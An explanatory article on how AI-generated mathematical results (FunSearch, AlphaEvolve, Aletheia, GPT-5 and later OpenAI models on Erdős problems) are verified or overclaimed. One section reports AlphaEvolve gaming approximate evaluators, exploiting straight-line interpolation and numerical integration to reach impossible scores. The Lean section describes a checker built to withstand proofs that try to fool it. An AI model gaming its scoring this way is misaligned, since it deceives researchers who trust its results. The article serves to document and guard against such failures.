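Two Google DeepMind systems, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), search for mathematical objects such as large sets of points. Anyone with a laptop can run a short program to confirm that an object has the stated properties, whereas the biology disputes depend on prompts, logs and unpublished drafts that outsiders can't see. The systems' best-known results have held up, but AlphaEvolve also exploited its evaluators when they only approximated the mathematics.

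### Cap sets

A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three distinct vectors sum to zero modulo 3. In other words, no three of them add up to a vector whose entries are all multiples of 3. For example, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set in two dimensions. They contain four triples:

- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,0) = (1,1)
- (0,0) + (0,1) + (1,1) = (1,2)
- (0,0) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,1)
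- (0,1) + (1,0) + (1,1) = (2,2)

None of the sums is zero, so the set passes. Adding (2,2) would make it fail, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which is zero modulo 3.

Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions there are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors, which is too many for anyone to try every subset.

FunSearch looks for a program that builds a large cap set, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. It ranks all the vectors with a priority function, then goes down the list and adds each vector that doesn't complete a forbidden triple. Any ranking produces a cap set, so a poor priority function only makes the set smaller.

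A language model rewrites the priority function, which at first gives every vector the same priority. Each prompt contains two earlier functions, with the better one last, and the model writes the next. The harness runs it, checks that the result is a cap set, and counts the vectors. To stop the search from getting stuck on one idea, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. From time to time it deletes the worst half of the populations and restarts each of them from a good program in a surviving population. The published results took about a million samples from the model.

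### 512 vectors in eight dimensions

FunSearch matched the largest known cap sets in dimensions three to seven. In dimension eight, it found one with 512 vectors, beating the previous record of 496.

An ordinary computer can check the new set in a few seconds at most. For any two vectors, exactly one third vector brings the sum to zero, so a program calculates that vector for each of the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirms that it isn't also in the set. The person running the check doesn't need to trust Google DeepMind or the language model.

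The researchers also simplified the winning program by hand into a description of four groups of 128 vectors. The first group contains half of the 2⁸ = 256 vectors without zeros, those in which at least two of three specified pairs of entries match. A mathematician can study this description to see why the set works, which would be much harder with only a list of 512 vectors.

The novelty of a cap set is also easier to judge than that of a crystal, because a critic could refute it just by producing an earlier cap set of the same size. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) still credited FunSearch with beating the best known bounds.

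Google DeepMind (2023) announced the "first discoveries in open problems in mathematical sciences using LLMs". Some press coverage wrongly reported that FunSearch had solved the cap set problem. A set larger than the one it found may exist in dimension eight, and how fast the maximum size grows with the dimension *n* is also unknown. Romera-Paredes and colleagues raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180ⁿ to 2.2202ⁿ, but the best upper bound is 2.756ⁿ. People contributed to the improvement in the lower bound by noticing a symmetry in one of FunSearch's programs and restricting the search to symmetric solutions, which let it reach higher dimensions.

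The same paper has a second result that is harder to verify. FunSearch evolved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On simulated problems with 100,000 items, the rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule called best fit. The bins can be counted exactly for each test problem, but the evidence that the rule is better in general comes from a sample of test cases, as does the evidence that a GPU kernel is correct.

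### A matrix scheme with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines, while FunSearch changed a single function. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication.

The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, at the cost of more additions. One entry of the result should be *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, and Strassen gets it by adding two of his seven products:

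*a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) + (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂.

The two middle terms cancel. The method saves a multiplication because both products also help with other entries. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. In 2022, an earlier DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, reached 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers.

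The same kind of expansion verifies the 48-product scheme. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and a formula for each of the 16 entries of the result combines these products. Multiplied out, each formula becomes a sum over the 256 possible pairs of one entry from each matrix. Four of these pairs must have the coefficient 1 and the other 252 must have 0. A computer can check all 4,096 conditions without rounding because the coefficients are exact numbers. If they all hold, the scheme is correct for every pair of matrices.

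### Older schemes with 46

The record of 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices applies to methods that do not require the entries to commute, meaning that *xy* = *yx*. Among methods that do require this, Shmuel Winograd published one in 1968 that also takes 48 multiplications, and Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

Winograd's method uses the identity

*x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ = (*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) − *x*₁*x*₂ − *y*₁*y*₂.

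The *x*s come from a row of the first matrix and the *y*s from a column of the second. The last two terms each depend on only one of the matrices, so the method can calculate them once and reuse them. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs two products that combine both matrices, for 32 in all. The four rows and four columns need two products each, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *y*₂*x*₂, where the left-hand side has *x*₂*y*₂. These are equal for numbers but usually differ for matrices, so the identity fails if the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme always keeps the entries of the first matrix to the left of those of the second, so it also works for blocks.

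This matters because fast methods for large matrices apply a small scheme repeatedly. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes five rounds, each splitting the matrices into a 4×4 grid of blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme then needs 48⁵ (about 255 million) multiplications, compared with 282 million for Strassen's. Winograd's identity cannot be applied to blocks this way, and using it directly on the full matrices takes about 538 million. A programmer could still use Waksman's method in the last round, where the entries are ordinary numbers.

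The older methods therefore did not already achieve AlphaEvolve's result, but a headline about "48 multiplications" is misleading unless it mentions that the scheme works even when the matrix entries don't commute.

The original scheme also offered no saving for real matrices, because its coefficients include complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers. A few weeks later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, 2025) gave a version with only rational coefficients, which works in any arithmetic except where 1 + 1 = 0. Exact schemes can still differ in the rounding error they accumulate on a computer, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers another version with 48 multiplications to reduce this error.

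The scheme is correct and new, but so far its importance is theoretical. With additions included, the first version in Dumas's paper takes about 10.8*n*^2.79 operations for matrices of size *n*. The usual version of Strassen's method takes about 6*n*^2.81, which is less for any matrix that a computer could store. A second version in the same paper lowers the factor from 10.8 to 7, but its technique speeds up Strassen's method too.

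### Scores better than the best possible

AlphaEvolve did worse when the evaluator could not check a property exactly. Many of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave it involve continuous functions, or conditions that must hold at infinitely many points. A computer usually approximates these, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited the approximation.

One problem is to find the smallest number of triangles a large network can contain when a given share of all possible pairs of points are linked. For example, if the points are split into two equal groups and links run only between the groups, half of all pairs are linked and there are no triangles. With three equal groups, two-thirds of all pairs are linked, and 22.2% of all triples form triangles. The mathematician Alexander Razborov has already worked out the minimum for every density of links. Plotted against density, the minimum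 forms a series of arcs that bulge upwards between values like those in these two examples.

AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted them as points, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better. But the true curve is made of arcs that bulge upwards, and a straight line between two points on such an arc runs below it. At a link density of 60%, the line between the two example networks is at a triangle density of 13.3%, below the minimum of 14.2% given by Razborov's formula. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible. The resulting area was smaller than the area under the true curve, which is impossible for a valid answer.

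Georgiev and colleagues noticed quickly because they knew the right answer. On an open problem, the same score could have looked like a discovery.

The repaired evaluator used provable bounds instead of straight lines. Removing links never creates a triangle, so at any link density below that of the three-group network, the minimum triangle density is at most that network's 22.2%. Adding links raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in link density. The new score was the area under these bounds, which cannot be smaller than the area under the true curve. With only the two example networks, the bound at 60% link density is 22.2%, which is valid but far too high, and adding more networks lowers it. After this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

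An earlier experiment had failed in a similar way. The evaluator estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score. For example, suppose a program estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by averaging the function's values at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else has an integral of 0, but the program's estimate is 1. For several related problems, the team allowed only step functions, which are constant on intervals of equal length. A computer can integrate these by addition, and AlphaEvolve improved on the previous results.

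Rounding is another source of error, because computers normally store only about 16 digits of a number. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast evaluator that rounds and a slower one that calculates with exact fractions. An alternative is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it, so the final range must contain the true answer.

Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements have not passed such a check, including some proposed spherical designs. A spherical design is a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial up to a certain degree has the same average as over the whole sphere. The team accepted a set if the error was below 10⁻⁸ and left a rigorous check for later, so these sets are strong candidates but have not been proven to be designs.

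Even an exact score can mislead when the question is about what happens as numbers grow without limit. In one problem, AlphaEvolve searched for sets of *N* numbers with few distinct sums and products. At the sizes tested, its sets seemed to beat the best known growth rate of *N*^1.5. The counts were right, but the researchers concluded that the advantage came from the sets being small and would disappear for larger ones.

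### The 67 problems

Besides the many rediscoveries, the paper describes improvements, some of them tiny, on at least 16 of the 67 problems, and at least six problems on which AlphaEvolve clearly fell short. The table shows examples of each outcome.

| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most unit spheres that can touch another one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 | improved |
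| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | improved |
| Largest set of numbers modulo 205 with no two differing by a square | 12 | 12 | matched |
| Greatest possible minimum distance between 7 points on a unit sphere | 1.2569 | 1.2569 | matched |
| Longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sums of every *d*th term stay between −2 and 2, for all *d* | 1,160 | 380 | missed |
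| Highest chance that three random numbers add up to less than twice a fourth | 0.4007 | 0.389 | missed |

For the sequence of +1s and −1s, AlphaEvolve reached 380 only after the researchers suggested a type of sequence to try. Without the hint, its progress slowed at about 200. Hints made a large difference on other problems too. One was to find a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to some limit. AlphaEvolve beat the record only after the researchers gave it code for a classical construction. Georgiev and colleagues say that experts in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did.

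They also report that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scores to guide the system towards valid solutions. The two accounts are compatible, since writing a first evaluator can be quick even if finding its flaws is slow. An exact check shows that the final object is correct, but not how much credit the people who prepared the search deserve.

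### Confirmed, improved or already known

Other mathematicians have since confirmed some of the results in ways that go beyond checking a construction. One problem asks how to write *N*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *N*) as a product of *N* factors so that the smallest factor is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve beat an existing program for 20 values of *N*. Later work used integer programming to calculate the optimum for these values and found that AlphaEvolve had reached it for 10 of them.

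In another case, Georgiev and colleagues had assumed they knew exactly which constants satisfy an inequality about polynomials. AlphaEvolve's examples suggested the range was slightly larger, because the researchers had overlooked one of the problem's conditions. They used this finding to propose two new inequalities, which a mathematician named Tang proved after the paper's first release.

Several of AlphaEvolve's records were soon beaten. For a problem that compares the sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve raised a lower bound from 1.1447 to 1.1584. Two later papers raised it to 1.1731 with methods closer to the original human construction. On a problem about functions, AlphaEvolve improved the best result from 0.8892 to 0.8962, and then Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016. After seeing this, the DeepMind team ran AlphaEvolve for longer and got 0.961.

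Some of the competing results differ only in later decimal places. One problem is to fit circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The team had published rounded values, other groups improved the later digits, and a short new run of AlphaEvolve then beat their results. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that further gains of this kind depend mostly on how much computing time someone is willing to use.

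At least one announced improvement, to a bound in an uncertainty principle, was already out of date. The principle limits how closely a function and its Fourier transform (its breakdown into waves) can both be concentrated around zero. The first AlphaEvolve report gave a correct upper bound of 0.3521 but compared it with the wrong baseline. It claimed to lower the bound from 0.353, but earlier work had already reached 0.3283, as the later paper makes clear, and three other mathematicians had announced 0.3102. AlphaEvolve eventually reached 0.3216.

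Exact checks also let outsiders compare their own systems with AlphaEvolve without access to it. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The DeepMind team also publishes constructions and code in an online repository. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites a July 2026 version of that repository.

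## The Erdős problems: known results announced as new, and the review that followed

It is harder to check whether a proof is new than whether a cap set is. A cap set can be compared with earlier sets by size, but an earlier proof may be a passing remark in a paper on another subject. AI companies ran into this difficulty with the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996 and left hundreds of open questions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on erdosproblems.com, which marks each as open or solved. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them open, according to OpenAI's paper *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025).

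### Ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been using ChatGPT to search the literature, and he tried it on a problem from Bloom's list. "It just told me there was a reference," he said to Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from an academic post to work for OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to 11 others.

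In October 2025, Sellke wrote on X that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Fortune (2025) reported. Sellke was describing how a website listed the problems, whereas Weil was claiming that no one had solved them before.

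Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On Bloom's site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake. OpenAI's paper, published the following month, describes the ten solutions as previously published. It also lists ten cases of partial progress found in the existing literature, one fewer than the posts had claimed.

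The literature search was useful, although OpenAI had to withdraw the claim that it had produced new solutions. Erdős scattered his problems over many sources, and mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. For someone who only wants the answer, a reference is as good as a new proof, and it comes with the author's explanation. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding literature.

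### 700 problems and four new answers

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic attempt by Google DeepMind. From 2 to 9 December 2025, the company ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and a built-in verifier, also a language model, rejects those it finds faulty. Mathematicians examined the rest.

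| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | 700 |
| Answers that the verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers with no earlier solution found | 4 |

Human graders found that 137 of the 200 answers they checked were fundamentally flaw​ed, even though the verifier had passed them.

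Another 50 answers were correct but did not address the intended question, usually because Aletheia had not been given the definitions that Bloom's site uses. It misinterpreted "complete", for example. A list of numbers is usually called complete if every large enough whole number is a sum of different numbers from the list, and strongly complete if this remains true after deleting any finite number of entries. The powers of 2 are complete but not strongly complete, because without the 1 their sums are all even. A proof of completeness may therefore be trivial even when a proof of strong completeness would be hard.

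In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had made the mistake. Problem 75 was not trivial as Bloom's site stated it, and Aletheia solved it. The site had copied the statement accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts pointed out that his wording there was flawed, so the proof answered a question he had not meant to ask.

That left 13 answers. Aletheia had found five of them in the literature. It had worked out another four itself, but the reviewers then found earlier solutions. A 1981 paper had answered one of the four, problem 1089, in an offhand remark, and its authors seemed unaware that they had solved an Erdős problem. The researchers saw no sign in Aletheia's logs that it had copied these four solutions, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

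The literature search took longer than any other step. At one point the team counted nine new solutions. The number fell as the researchers searched further, then consulted outside experts, and finally published a first version of the paper. Every reduction came from what they found in the literature, not from an error in a proof. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey published in July 2026, still gives an outdated count of five new solutions and eight known ones.

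Two of the four remaining answers solve only part of a problem, and a third follows immediately from published results. Feng and colleagues say none of the four would merit a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student exercises. They make a partial exception for problem 1051, which they consider slightly non-trivial and which led to a joint paper by mathematicians and AI systems.

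The team also explains why so many of the solutions were already known. The problems an AI system can solve tend to be the easier ones, and a mathematician who found an easy answer might have mentioned it only in passing or never published it. A harder problem is less likely to have an overlooked solution, because more people have looked for one. The team suspects that even the remaining four solutions may have been found before.

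Four out of 700 is an imprecise success rate because nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier rejected, and most of the first human graders were not specialists in the problems they assessed. Still, Feng and colleagues published every stage, so readers can see how much work the four results required.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

Experts can disagree even about whether a proof is correct. Four of the five mathematicians who graded Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051 accepted it. The fifth rejected it because a step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the paper uses a proof from another run.

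A proof in Lean avoids this kind of disagreement, because every step has to follow from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. But an AI system rewarded for passing might also look for a way around the check. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a stricter checker called Comparator, maintained by the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement and treats the submitted proof as potentially hostile:

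1. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, so that code hidden in the proof cannot change the verdict.
2. It compares the submitted statement, and every definition the statement depends on, with the trusted copy. A system that redefined "prime" to make a theorem easy would fail here.
3. It allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which counts as an extra axiom and therefore fails.
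4. It replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel from the beginning, without relying on anything the system's own copy of Lean had accepted.

A proof that passes is correct unless the kernel, Comparator or the sandbox has a bug. This is a much stronger guarantee than a referee can give, but it covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant.

One wording of Problem 124 concerns certain sets of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different powers of 3, different powers of 4 and different powers of 7. Counting the number 1 as a power of each base makes this too easy, because a short proof then works. The proof adds the powers in order of size, starting with the three 1s, which produce every whole number up to 3. For any later power *x*, the smaller powers of 3 add up to at least (*x* − 1)/2, those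 of 4 to at least (*x* − 1)/3 and those of 7 to at least (*x* − 1)/6, for a total of at least *x* − 1. If the smaller powers can already produce every number up to their total, adding *x* extends that range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step produces every whole number.

Without the 1s, nothing adds up to 1 or 2, so this argument fails at the first step, and the question becomes much harder. Lean would correctly accept the short proof of the easy version, but only a person who knows why the question was asked can tell that the 1s should be left out.

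Sometimes it isn't clear which version of a problem is right. Another team's agent worked on problem 741, which involves the density of a set of whole numbers, the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. This share may keep fluctuating as one counts higher, so mathematicians also use an upper and a lower density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the agent disproved the statement for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the version for lower density remains open.

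A system that tries many problems will also solve a disproportionate number of flawed ones. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about number sequences, warns that wrongly formalised conjectures are probably easier to resolve than correct ones. Suppose 5% of 1,000 formal statements are flawed, and a system solves half of the flawed ones but only 1% of the others. It will solve 25 flawed statements and about ten sound ones, and Lean will have accepted all the proofs. A search can find the few errors in a test harness in the same way, but here the errors are in the formal statements.

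A Lean check also doesn't show whether a theorem has been proved before. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's system Aristotle translated the proofs into Lean. One was problem 397, for which Aletheia had earlier found the same simple counterexample. The Lean proof was correct, but the result had been known for more than a decade. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that the problem had appeared in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad.

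### A public record of who solved what

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki to track such cases. It separates problems that AI systems solved alone from those they solved with people, and notes whether related literature has been found. In September 2026, the survey *From Solvers to Research* counted the wiki's entries, using data that ended on 30 June. It counted 57 problems in the category for AI working alone, 24 for which earlier literature was found afterwards, 37 where the AI system built on known literature, and 116 where people and AI worked together. The survey counts each problem once per category, so the same problem may appear in several categories.

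The wiki's categories would have prevented the misunderstanding of October 2025, when it took only a few posts for people to start describing a solution found in the literature as new. They also distinguish a proof that is new from one that nobody has found in the literature, since someone may still find an earlier publication.

In January 2026, Tao announced one such result, for problem 728, with careful qualifications. He wrote that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. The solution was in the spirit of the question as the website's community had reconstructed it. To the best of the community's knowledge, the result was not in the literature, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. Kevin Barreto, who was partly responsible for the solution and is one of Feng's coauthors, says the argument appears to be inspired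 by earlier work of the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

Much of the checking happens in the comments on Bloom's site. Quanta Magazine describes how Wouter van Doorn posted progress he had made without AI on a problem, and Tao claimed to have found a flaw. After a rapid exchange, van Doorn convinced him. This review is quick and public, but it depends on a few people having the time.

It is also hard to tell from a register how often AI systems succeed. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao pointed out that people announce successes but not failures. They often leave out how many attempts a result took, what it cost and how much a mathematician helped.

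### A fixed list and a fixed budget

Bloom had long objected to treating his website as a test of AI, because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. In September 2026, he and Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, released a benchmark that addresses most of Tao's complaints. Bloom selected 68 conjectures from the 65 open problems he considered the hardest and most interesting on the site. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI system gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and must submit a Lean proof or disproof that passes Comparator.

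A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Epoch didn't yet know Astra's prices, so it measured spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices, which gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. When Epoch later corrected the costs, it excluded a third solution by Astra, which had cost $405.

The excluded solution was to problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the answer is no, because the fraction can be as small as one likes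 if the set is large enough. The proof does not show how large the set has to be, although Bloom thinks a little more work would.

In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra resolved five of the 68 problems at least once, including problem 1. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. These results are harder to compare than the two from the main run, because the budgets and the agent's setup varied. The main run and the further attempts together cost more than $220,000.

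Bloom's selection also makes rediscovery less likely. "Open" still means only that he knows of no solution, but specialists have worked on most of these problems for decades, and someone would probably have noticed a published proof. The originality of the proofs is harder to judge. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that mathematicians have not yet properly digested Astra's proofs. After a first look, they think the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments.

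The formal statements remain a possible weakness. Most came from Formal Conjectures, an open library maintained by Google DeepMind, but AI translated 18 of them into Lean. Bloom reviewed these, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says the group was looking for more expert reviewers because errors might remain.

The benchmark may also underestimate what AI systems can do, since a system can find a correct proof and fail to formalise it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how often the distance 1 can occur between points in a plane. The conjecture, problem 90, is one of the best known on the list. The written proof was 18 pages, but its Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. Bloom, who had rebuked OpenAI seven months earlier, counts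 this solution among those that mark a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematics.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems on the list had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release earlier that month.

### The Navier–Stokes announcement

Before that release, on 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is to determine whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, always remain well-behaved. It is one of seven Millennium Problems, each with a prize of $1 million. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

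Much of the criticism was about attribution. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement objecting to the rushed announcement, which they said had left no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas for this result, but the company denied it. A formal proof cannot settle such a dispute because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

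Tao worried about the effect on other researchers, writing that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians may therefore stop sharing promising ideas. That would also weaken the review of AI results, which relies on people discussing unfinished work in public.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which the company gave its model about 4,000 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

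The figure of 4,000 gives some idea of how often the model failed, information that companies had rarely disclosed. But dividing the number of manuscripts by 4,000 does not give a success rate, because OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish and one problem may lead to several manuscripts. The company did not release its prompts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said it should also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

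About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. Most results came from the same standard procedure, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* names two exceptions, a theorem about where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. These two results are therefore poor evidence of what the model does in a typical three-hour run.

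On 7 October, almost immediately after releasing the papers, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It revised another 14 to repair proofs, clarify assumptions and correct an outdated citation. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which draws on Scientific American, credits experts with finding the sign error. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day.

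Outside reviewers have covered only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant and found only one with a formal verification. Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he read had better citations of other authors.

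Press reports up to late November mention no manuscript that merely repeats a known theorem. So soon after publication, that is weak evidence that the results are new. DeepMind's reviewers had only 13 correct answers to compare with the literature, and the comparison was still their longest step. OpenAI's release has 372 families of results, many in specialised fields where few people know the older papers.

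The results that overlap with Bloom's list are easier to assess. He fixed the questions in August, before OpenAI published its answers, and chose problems that specialists knew well. Where OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of the same formal statement, anyone can check it with Comparator. For those results, an undetected error or a forgotten earlier solution is unlikely, so mathematicians can concentrate on understanding the proofs and tracing their ideas.
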